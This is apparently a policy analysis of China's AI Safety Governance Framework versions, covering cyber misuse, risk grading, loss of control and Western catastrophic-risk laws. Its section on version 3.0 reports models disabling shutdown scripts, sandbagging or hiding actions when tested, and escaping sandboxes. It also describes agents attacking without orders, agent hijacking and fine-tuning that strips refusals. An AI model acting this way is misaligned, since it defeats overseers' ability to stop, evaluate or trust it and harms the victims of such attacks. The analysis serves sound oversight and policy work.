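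Version 2.0 also warns that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise, but a criminal can download an open-source one and adapt it without dealing with the developer. With suitable examples, the criminal might train it to answer requests that it used to refuse, or to write phishing emails in the style of a particular bank.

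The countermeasure is a single recommendation to strengthen "the assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Such assessment could help with inherited defects, since a developer who finds a flaw before release can prevent its spread. It does much less about malicious models, because a criminal needs only a capable model that is easy to adapt, whether or not it has a flaw.

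The recommendation could be read more broadly if the ease of removing a model's refusals counts as a security flaw. Assessors could then fine-tune the model on a small set of harmful examples before release and measure how much it helps an attacker. The recommendation does not ask for this test or set a result that should delay publication, so a developer could carry out the assessment, learn that the safeguards are easy to remove and release the model anyway.

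Researchers were already studying more direct defences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports Chinese papers on defending against malicious fine-tuning, and on "unlearning", which tries to remove harmful information from a model after training. Unlike account suspensions or filters on a provider's servers, both could still work after a criminal downloads the model. One problem with unlearning is that attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge. A defence against malicious fine-tuning would also have to let honest companies adapt the model, which is one of the main reasons to release it openly.

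### How risk grading works

Version 1.0 proposed to grade AI systems but gave no method. Version 2.0 grades AI risks by three factors: the application scenario, or what people use the system for; its level of intelligence; and the scale of its use. SESEC lists five levels:

1. low risk
2. moderate risk
3. considerable risk
4. major risk
5. extremely serious risk

Risk grading is meant to match safety measures to the danger, so a company should take more care with a system that controls a power station than with one that recommends films. Version 2.0 leaves much of the detail to sector authorities, which it asks to adopt and adapt the method. Sheehan and Singer find it "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard on grading.

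#### Grading a public coding agent

The method leaves much undecided. Suppose, for example, that anyone can subscribe to a coding agent that writes and tests programs and can also find previously unknown flaws in software. Each of the three factors gives reasons for both a lower grade and a higher one.

| Factor | Reason for a lower grade | Reason for a higher grade |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Most customers write ordinary software | A customer could search for flaws in the software of a bank or hospital |
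| Level of intelligence | A person chooses the task and checks the result | The agent can find a flaw and test ways to exploit it by itself |
| Scale | Each customer works on only a few projects | Many people have access, and one attack can reach thousands of computers |

The application scenario is difficult to establish because users help determine it. A film recommendation system has a fairly fixed purpose, but people may use the same coding agent to repair a shop's website or to help attack it. Grading the agent by its advertised purpose would leave out the risk of an attack, while grading by the worst possible use would put almost every capable coding agent near the top of the risk scale.

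Level of intelligence is also ambiguous. An assessor might measure how well the agent performs in normal use, or how much a skilled attacker can get it to do with extra tools and repeated attempts. The second approach shows the potential for misuse better, but it requires more work and expertise. For scale, the assessor would have to decide whether to count customers or possible victims. These numbers can differ greatly, because a single customer who knows of a serious flaw in common software could attack thousands of companies.

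Even if assessors agreed about each factor, they would need a rule for combining them. In an invented scoring system where 1 is the lowest level and 5 the highest, the coding agent might receive 2 for its application scenario, 5 for intelligence and 4 for scale. The average is about 3.7, which rounds to level 4, major risk. Using the highest score instead would make the agent an extremely serious risk (level 5), while using only the application scenario score would make it a moderate one (level 2).

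The choice of rule also affects small companies. If a start-up offered the same agent to fewer people, its score for scale might fall to 1 and its average to about 2.7, which would count as considerable risk. But an attacker would gain as much from one account with the start-up as from one with the larger provider. Counting scale makes more sense for harms that grow steadily with the number of users, such as poor advice, than for a rare harm that one user can cause.

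Open-weight models are also harder to grade, because the original developer may know how many times people have downloaded a model, but not how many copies they made or what they do with them. A developer that grades the model before release therefore has to predict its scale and application scenario. Leaving the grading to each company that deploys the model would miss criminals who train malicious versions, since they will not take part.

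SESEC describes the method as a way to grade risks, although its three factors mostly describe an AI system and its use. The same coding agent could pose a low risk of emotional dependence and a major risk of cyber misuse. A single grade would hide this difference, leaving the provider with little idea of which safeguards to strengthen. Separate grades would be more informative, but regulators would then have to interpret "level of intelligence" separately for each risk, since skill in finding software flaws matters greatly for cyber misuse and hardly at all for emotional dependence.

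### Loss of control in the two versions

Version 1.0 already included loss of control. In item 3.2.4(c), among the ethical risks, TC260 warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The item does not mention cyberattacks, but some of this behaviour could involve them. For example, an AI system might break into other people's computers to get more computing power or to store a copy of itself.

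To address ethical risks as a group, version 1.0 recommended efficient emergency controls on AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. An agent outside those sectors could cause just as much harm if it had internet access. The recommendation also focused more on responding to emergencies than on keeping people in control beforehand.

Version 2.0 gives loss of control more prominence than version 1.0 did. It makes preventing loss of control one of the Framework's governing principles. It also adds an appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", which begins with human control and recommends that humans "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For "extreme situations", it proposes emergency stops, including circuit breakers and "one-click control".

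A circuit breaker usually works automatically, like the one in a house that cuts the electricity when the current becomes dangerous. An AI system could have a similar mechanism that blocks its internet access if it begins to scan computers outside its assigned network. One-click control suggests that a person triggers the stop. The automatic mechanism could stop an agent within seconds, and a person could then decide whether it may resume.

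Both work only while the system stays within their reach. If an agent had already copied itself to another company's server, turning off the original would not stop the copy. Emergency stops are therefore most useful alongside restrictions on what an agent can access. Someone also has to decide what counts as an extreme situation. A threshold that is too low will interrupt legitimate security tests, while one that is too high may trigger the mechanism only after the first break-in.

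The passages on human control that Sheehan and Singer quote do not mention cyberattacks either. The passages are general enough that they would cover an agent that attacks a computer without permission, but they list no specific warning signs for providers to look for, such as attempts to leave an isolated test environment.

These measures have little effect on misuse. When a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital, a human is making the final decision, and the system may obey every instruction to start or stop. The measures protect the public from such an attacker only when someone else holds the controls. A provider could use the same switch to cut off the criminal, but only if the model ran on the provider's servers and the provider knew about the attack.

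Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" (失控) in Chinese literature. It identified two senses: something fails to operate according to rules or human wishes, or humans lose the ability to manage it. A faulty coding agent that deletes a customer's files is out of control in the first sense but not the second, because the customer can still turn it off. Version 2.0's entry on weapons knowledge uses the phrase in a third sense, for information that spreads too widely. A search for the phrase would therefore return passages about accidents, systems that humans can no longer manage, and terrorists using chatbots.

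### Chinese disagreement over priority

Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considers extreme risks one of the most important parts of the update. In an explanation of version 2.0 that Sheehan and Singer cite, he writes that it brought existential risks into policy considerations, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and the emergence of uncontrollable behaviour. Sheehan and Singer think such commentaries help show how influential scholars understand the Framework, but are an imperfect guide to how the authorities will carry it out. Hong also described version 2.0 to China Daily as China's response to shared international ideas such as "trustworthy AI".

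Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the researcher Wang Yingchun sees a major leap in the Framework's aim, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The new principle and appendix support his view that human control has become more important. His contrast with version 1.0 is less convincing, because that version already listed the risk that AI might try to seize control from humans. Much of version 2.0 also still deals with ordinary risks, including false output, data leaks and unlawful content.

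Other Chinese experts had raised the subject at a high level before version 2.0 appeared. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about loss of control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The legal scholar Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences later proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The suspension would apply to a whole technology, whereas version 2.0's emergency stops would work on individual systems.

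The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, gave loss of control a lower priority in a report of 24 November 2025. It proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It rated loss of control from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities, as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

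CAICT's published testing is consistent with that ranking. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT's safety benchmark once covered topics such as "Appeal for power". The benchmark's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to invent false information. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

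The ranking does not directly contradict version 2.0, because the Framework can list a severe risk and recommend precautions without claiming that the risk is urgent. CAICT also answers to a different ministry and was advising on where to focus first. Sheehan and Singer see the order of priorities as an open question, since the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control political content. Similarly, the World Internet Conference's experts warned in November 2025 of risks to human survival, but the official summaries of its opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

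CAICT defined loss of control narrowly, tying it to artificial general intelligence and self-awareness. An agent needs neither to break into a computer without permission, and could do so because a break-in helps it complete its task. CAICT's low estimate of the likelihood of loss of control is therefore little guide to how likely such break-ins are. In the same report, CAICT warned that coding models could enable "autonomous, unmanned, and wide-scale cyberattacks", and it tested 15 of them for cyber misuse and other risks.

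CAICT also made its estimate before some important evidence was available. Less than ten months later, version 3.0 cited industry reports that a model had escaped its test environment and entered real systems. By then the regulator was voicing concern too. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

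## Version 3.0 (September 2026): what the successor keeps and changes

Version 3.0 has the same basic design as version 2.0. TC260 again sorts risks into inherent, application and derivative ones, pairs them with technical and governance measures, and gives safety guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. The largest changes concern agents and cyberattacks. Version 3.0 now lists attacks by agents that nobody told to attack as a separate risk, and it adds an appendix on managing agents that takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages.

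### The drafters' reasons

In the preface, TC260 attributes the revision to a year of rapid progress in AI. Models had become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems. Agents had become better at using tools and working across applications, and had reached the general public through products such as personal assistants and agent-equipped phones. TC260 links this shift from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks" to two new dangers: cyberattacks are becoming more automated, larger and more sophisticated, which upsets the balance between attackers and defenders, and security problems in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also sees signs that AI systems are starting to improve themselves, and urges vigilance about whether progress will outrun human foresight and control.

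A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. The box also includes the model that broke out of its test environment and into real systems. That case resembles the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but TC260 names no company, model or date.

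The first two examples also pose a problem for version 2.0's safeguards. An emergency stop is of little use if the agent can edit the program that stops it, and a test of dangerous abilities may give a falsely reassuring result if the model hides them. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt AI systems and the validity of safety evaluations.

Chinese officials had already been more specific about the source of the danger. Shortly before the release, Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, said that cutting-edge models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. She also cited recent incidents at "several tech giants" in which models got past sandboxes during safety tests and reached external production systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity,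 OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as markers of a new stage in cyber conflict. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises a magazine article in which he described that stage as industrialised vulnerability discovery, fully automated attack and defence, and AI fighting AI. He also warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Neither Chen nor Wang was explaining version 3.0, so their remarks are evidence of what worried the government at the time, not of why the drafters chose a particular wording. Wang's remarks are more relevant to version 3.0 because the CAC guided its drafting.

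### How version 3.0 words cyberattack misuse

TC260 now gives cyberattacks their own subsection, item 2.2.3, on AI's impact on cybersecurity. Its three entries cover the spread of attack capabilities, defences that lag behind, and autonomous attacks.

In the first entry, which covers misuse, TC260 says that AI greatly lowers the technical barrier to cyberattacks and lets attackers carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. Attackers can also build and spread autonomous cyber weapons, which makes attacks larger, more persistent and harder to detect. Version 1.0 listed techniques such as password cracking and phishing, in which an attacker used AI for separate steps. The new entry describes an attacker who states a goal and leaves most of the steps to AI.

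The entry also covers both lower barriers to attack and cyber weapons, which version 1.0 put in separate entries. Version 2.0 did not name cyber weapons in the title of its weapons entry. Version 3.0 mentions people with little technical skill and autonomous weapons in the same sentence, which comes much closer to describing the fear that a beginner could cause widespread damage.

TC260 still gives no measure of uplift. The entry does not define a "complex" attack or compare what people can do with and without AI. It describes the harm only as undermining the stability and security of network systems, without specifying a number of victims or an amount of damage. A developer could not tell from the entry alone whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

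In the second entry, on defence, TC260 warns that traditional security products, which often rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, risk "structural" failure as attacks become more automated and adapt their tactics. An antivirus program, for example, may compare a file with a list of known malicious code. An attacker can get past that list by using AI to rewrite the code for each victim.

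The same entry adds that uneven AI development is disturbing the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. TC260 does not say whose capabilities it means. The imbalance could be between large and small companies, but Chen's article suggests that Chinese officials are also thinking about an imbalance between countries.

### Attacks by autonomous agents

The third entry, item 2.2.3(c), covers autonomous conduct. TC260 describes an agent that oversteps the rules while pursuing a legitimate goal, forms the intention to attack by itself and then carries out the attack. It says that serious cases could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning. The nearest equivalents in version 2.0 were general passages on loss of control, and those that Sheehan and Singer quote do not mention cyberattacks.

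This risk differs from misuse because it requires a legitimate goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to collect prices from a supplier's website, but the prices are behind a login page. If the agent guesses an employee's password and logs in, it has attacked the supplier, although the company only wanted a price list. If the company had told it to break in, that would be misuse.

An outsider can also take over an agent and use it in an attack. TC260 covers this under a separate heading on agent security, which includes stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals and poisoned tools. Wang had warned about high-privilege agents such as OpenClaw, which can run commands and open files on a user's computer. Global Times paraphrased her as saying that an attacker who exploited one could turn it from a helpful assistant into a "covert accomplice".

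| Source of the attack | Entry in version 3.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs an AI system | 2.2.3(a), spread of attack capabilities | A criminal orders an agent to break into a hospital |
| An outsider takes over someone else's agent | 2.2.1, agent security | A poisoned plug-in makes an office assistant send out passwords |
| An agent attacks in pursuit of a legitimate task | 2.2.3(c), autonomous attacks | An agent breaks into a website to finish its research |

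The reference to an agent's "intention" could be hard to apply. An agent may exploit a flaw because this raises its score, without anything resembling a plan to harm the victim, and investigators may be unable to tell from its records whether it had such a plan. The victim needs help in either case. A later standard based on this entry would be easier to apply if it referred to unauthorised access instead of intention.

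In a second box, TC260 supports the risk with evidence that, in research and tests, advanced models repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks by themselves, broke through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. The simulated attacks show that a model can attack, but not that it would do so unprompted, because testers usually tell it to try. The breakouts are better evidence of autonomous conduct. TC260 blames weak constraints on models, poor isolation and inadequate real-time monitoring, all of which a developer can improve.

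Version 3.0 spreads autonomous conduct by AI across three risk categories. Models that seize permissions or outside resources without authorisation are an inherent risk, and autonomous cyberattacks are an application risk. The introduction to the risk list still places AI that escapes human control among the derivative risks. The technical measures are divided the same way, so a company trying to prevent one kind of incident may have to consult all three sets.

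### What the countermeasures restrict

The evidence on the new countermeasures comes mainly from commentary. The most detailed account of the appendix on agents is OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on a South Korean news site. It describes four requirements:

- each agent receives its own identity;
- it receives only the permissions that its task needs;
- a person approves high-risk operations; and
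- when an organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and shuts down any remaining processes.

OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring and delegation to approval and departure. The comparison also shows the limits of the approach, since an employer can restrict its own staff but not strangers. A company that follows the appendix could stop its price-collecting agent from trying passwords, but these controls, like version 2.0's emergency stops, would not hinder a criminal who runs an agent on a private computer.

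These measures therefore suit autonomous and hijacked agents better than misuse. The accounts by OhmyNews and Chinese state media describe no measure that would make models refuse an attacker's requests or have providers block them. This is weak evidence that version 3.0 lacks one, since the accounts summarise a long document for general readers. But the commentary gives no reason to think version 3.0 improved on version 2.0 in this respect.

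A drafter's remarks suggest that work on refusals is unfinished. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped write version 3.0, told the state broadcaster CCTV that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, the filters and trained refusals meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Without regular tests, neither regulators nor customers can easily tell whether guardrails work. Wang also wanted such testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components.

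Defenders may gain more from another proposal in the same report. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies share incident information with security companies and their customers. Version 1.0 had proposed sharing such information with AI developers and service providers. Under Tang's proposal, it would also reach possible victims, including those that do not use AI, although he was describing something industry groups could do, not a duty under version 3.0.

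### Thresholds, tests and release conditions

None of the three grading factors that TC260 carried over from version 2.0 measures cyber capability directly. OhmyNews mentions five levels and more detailed rules for individual industries. It calls the levels new, but version 2.0 already had them. It does not mention any level of cyber capability, such as being able to take over a defended company network without help, above which a developer would need extra safeguards.

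Version 3.0 gives testing more attention. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped write version 3.0, told CCTV that testing should follow changes in the technology, with evaluations at set stages and emergency tests when needed. He described three layers of checks, in which a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators re-examine a sample. The third party could help with cyber misuse, because a developer has a commercial reason to play down its own model's dangers. Li did not specify a test of offensive cyber ability or a result that would count as a failure.

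CCTV reports that under version 3.0, companies have to build safety into every step from design to launch, operation and withdrawal. But the document he was describing is advisory, so it cannot make a test a legal condition of release.

The closest thing to an entry condition in these accounts applies to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new technology under official supervision with some protection if things go wrong. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 provides for admission criteria in each field and conditions for exemption from liability. These sandboxes are meant to support innovation and are different from the isolated computers on which developers test models. A company that stays outside one can presumably still release its model under the ordinary rules.

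TC260 also has not settled how to handle the worst outcomes. Version 3.0's general principles call for research into common rules for responding to "catastrophic" AI risks, and for timely action against dangers to human survival. Version 3.0 describes the threat from cyberattacks much more specifically than version 2.0 did, but the published accounts don't show that it gives developers a more specific point at which to stop.

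### How analysts read it

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, sees the yearly updates as a policy of small, quick steps. In a CCTV interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he argued that agents needed their own category because their actions online now have effects in the physical world. The preface supports this explanation, though the boxes show that the drafters also worried about agents disobeying people.

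Wen acknowledged that version 3.0 is not mandatory but called it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. He said companies could also win users' trust by following it. If he is right, providers have a practical reason to adopt the measures before they become law. But version 3.0 sets no threshold for cyber misuse, so two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

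OhmyNews says American debate focuses on how powerful a model is, while China focuses on what AI does. The new entries on agents fit that description of China, but the contrast is too sharp because TC260 also grades risks by level of intelligence and warns about AI systems that improve themselves.

Others linked the document to diplomacy. Concordia AI headlined its newsletter of 23 September "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". Parts of the document do seem to address other governments. According to OhmyNews, its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These matter little to a Chinese software company, so Sheehan and Singer's view that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience may apply less well to version 3.0.

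## How the risk categories compare with Western definitions of catastrophic harm

Version 3.0 calls for common rules on "catastrophic" AI risks but sets no numerical threshold for what counts as catastrophic. Lawmakers in California and New York have set such thresholds. The European Union has not, but its code of practice describes the kind of help with cyberattacks that an AI developer must look for before releasing a model. Each of these texts covers only some AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the ones left out differ from text to text.

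### California: "catastrophic risk" in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, two weeks after version 2.0 appeared, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. In September 2024, the month version 1.0 appeared, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California State Assembly describes as an attempt to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models.

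The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two conditions for a "catastrophic risk", and both have to hold. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
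- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In California's SB 53, the casualty and damage figures apply to every item on the statute's list. Summaries sometimes present them as a separate item instead. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the figures as one of four alternatives, which would make any unsupervised cyberattack a catastrophic risk, however little harm it caused.

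The definition covers a model's expert help in making a nerve agent, but not the same quality of help in attacking a power grid if a person supervises the attack. The legislature's findings mention "malicious uses" and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which suggests that lawmakers were considering human attackers, but the definition leaves most of them out. TC260 made a similar distinction in version 1.0, where the measures on training data and end use name chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not cyber weapons.

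California's oversight test also does not match the distinction between misuse and autonomous conduct, because it depends on whether anyone supervises the attack rather than on who decided to attack. A criminal who releases an agent that chooses its own victims is misusing it, but the attack could still meet the test if nobody is supervising the agent. The statute does not define "meaningful", so a court might have to decide whether someone who approves one step in twenty is overseeing the rest.

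#### Who has duties in California

SB 53 applies to the developers of models, not the people who use them. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that SB 53 does not expressly limit its scope to developers based in California. A Chinese company with a large enough model might therefore have duties under SB 53, while the Framework remained only advice.

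With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For cyberattacks, the most relevant kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An unsupervised attack that caused $900 million in damage would not qualify as this kind of incident.

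SB 53 also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and use outside evaluators. They must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The law lets developers set the capability thresholds themselves and does not forbid them to release a model that crosses one. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster.

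### New York: the RAISE Act as amended

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act used a different definition. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, it targeted "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. The Future of Privacy Forum says the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

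New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, according to the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster finds that the new law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its compute and revenue thresholds. A cyberattack that falls outside SB 53 because people directed it therefore also falls outside the RAISE Act.

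The two states differ more in how they enforce the definition. Under New York's law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, but exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

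New York also requires large developers that operate a frontier model in the state to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the programme's costs. This resembles the registration of powerful systems that TC260 proposed in version 1.0. The New York statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so it is not a safety licence. Officials could use it to contact the company after a cyberattack, but not to assess how well its model can hack.

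### The EU Code: "cyber offence"

The EU's definition is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the binding AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing and following the Code, or in some other way.

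The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks, including "cyber offence", which it defines as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact of an attack. Examples include automated discovery of vulnerabilities, creation of exploits and scaling up of attacks.

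Misuse by a person therefore counts, whether or not that person supervises the model. The Code has a separate risk category, loss of control, for models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. A model that attacks somebody without being instructed to could fall under both categories.

The Code sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. It limits the category with words such as "large-scale", "sophisticated" and "significantly", and three conditions that apply to all systemic risks. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers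 would have these duties, and warned that the compute threshold might soon catch hundreds of models.

#### What a provider has to do before release

A signatory must assess each systemic risk before it puts a model on the market. It compares the result with risk levels it has set and justified itself. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The Code's rules for these tests specify some things that version 2.0's risk grading leaves open. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must check whether the safeguards survive jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A provider planning to release an open-weight model would have to assess how easily a criminal could remove its refusals.

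Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if the model contributed only indirectly. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines apply once the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model contributed.

### Which definition is closest to the Framework?

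The table sets these definitions beside the cyber entries in versions 1.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 also lists AI-enabled cyberattacks.

| Text | Actor | Kind of act | Scale | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, cyberattack entry | A person who abuses AI | Finding vulnerabilities, phishing, password cracking and similar techniques | No minimum | None; advice only |
| Version 1.0, dual-use entry | Unspecified | Designing cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities | A wide range of targets; no figure | None; advice only |
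| Version 3.0, misuse entry | Attackers, including unskilled ones | Complex attacks through plain-language instructions; autonomous cyber weapons | No minimum | None; advice only |
| Version 3.0, autonomous attack entry | An agent with a legitimate task | An attack that nobody ordered | Large-scale incidents in serious cases; no figure | None; advice only |
| SB 53 | A frontier model without meaningful human oversight | Any cyberattack | Over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage | Report within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a risk framework |
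| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Report within 72 hours; large developers also publish and follow a risk framework and file a disclosure statement |
| EU Code | Malicious actors whom a model helps | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure | Assess and reduce the risk before release; report serious breaches within five days |

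The EU's wording seems closest to the Framework's. Both the EU text and the misuse entries in versions 1.0 and 2.0 describe AI as lowering barriers for attackers, whereas SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The EU's examples of automated vulnerability discovery and attack scaling also resemble version 1.0's dual-use entry, which describes cyber weapons that find flaws and hit a wide range of targets. This doesn't necessarily mean that the EU and Chinese drafters influenced each other, because Biden's 2023 order used similar language before either text existed, and both groups may have known it.

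The EU category is still much narrower. Version 1.0's cyberattack entry covers any improvement in an attacker's efficiency, even saving ten minutes on a password. Under the EU category, a provider has to ask whether the help is significant, whether the attacks it enables are large and sophisticated, and whether the risk comes specifically from advanced capabilities. Those limits matter more to a company deciding what to test than the shared phrase about barriers.

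Version 3.0 treats attacks by autonomous agents as a separate cyber risk. The American laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act match this entry most closely, since they also single out cyberattacks by models that nobody is supervising. Unlike version 3.0's entry, their definitions do not depend on whether the model formed an "intention" to attack. The EU's cyber offence wording fits less well, because "enabling" an attack suggests that the model is helping someone else.

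*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, finds that members' safety policies typically include versions of two thresholds. One is whether a model could significantly help people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether it could carry out an entire attack without human intervention. Version 3.0 covers roughly the same two dangers. The American definitions mainly cover unsupervised attacks, while the EU's cyber offence category mainly covers help to attackers.

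### Four cases

The table shows how the definitions differ by applying each one to particular attacks, as if that definition had been in force at the time and had bound the developer concerned.

| Case | Framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails written by a chatbot | Covered | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Espionage campaign reported by Anthropic | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
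| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | Covered by version 3.0 | Right kind of conduct, too little known harm | Covered |
| Ransomware attack costing over $1 billion, directed by people | Covered | Not covered while people supervise it | Covered |

#### A phishing campaign

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing fake email from a bank, sends it to 100,000 people and empties the accounts of a few hundred who reply. Version 1.0 covers this because it names phishing emails among its attack techniques. Version 3.0's entry on the spread of attack capabilities is broad enough to cover it too.

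The American laws don't count a fraudster's campaign as catastrophic harm, because the fraudster supervises it and the losses are nowhere near $1 billion. Even if thousands of fraudsters together stole more than that, their separate campaigns would probably not be a "single incident". A company can choose to be stricter than the laws. Meta's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, has a threshold for "widespread economic damage" through large-scale fraud and scams.

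Under the EU Code, the phishing campaign may be large but is hardly sophisticated. Much weaker models can also write a good phishing email, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. The Code's reporting rules could still apply in an unusual case. If one of the emails led to a serious breach at a hospital and the provider suspected its model had written that email, the provider would have five days to report the breach, or two if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's work.

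#### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, the American AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Chinese government did not accept this and said that China opposes hacking.

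The Framework covers this attack regardless of who was responsible, because its misuse entries make no exception for governments. Version 3.0's entry describes the method quite well, but it does not require a provider to report the attack or a government to investigate it.

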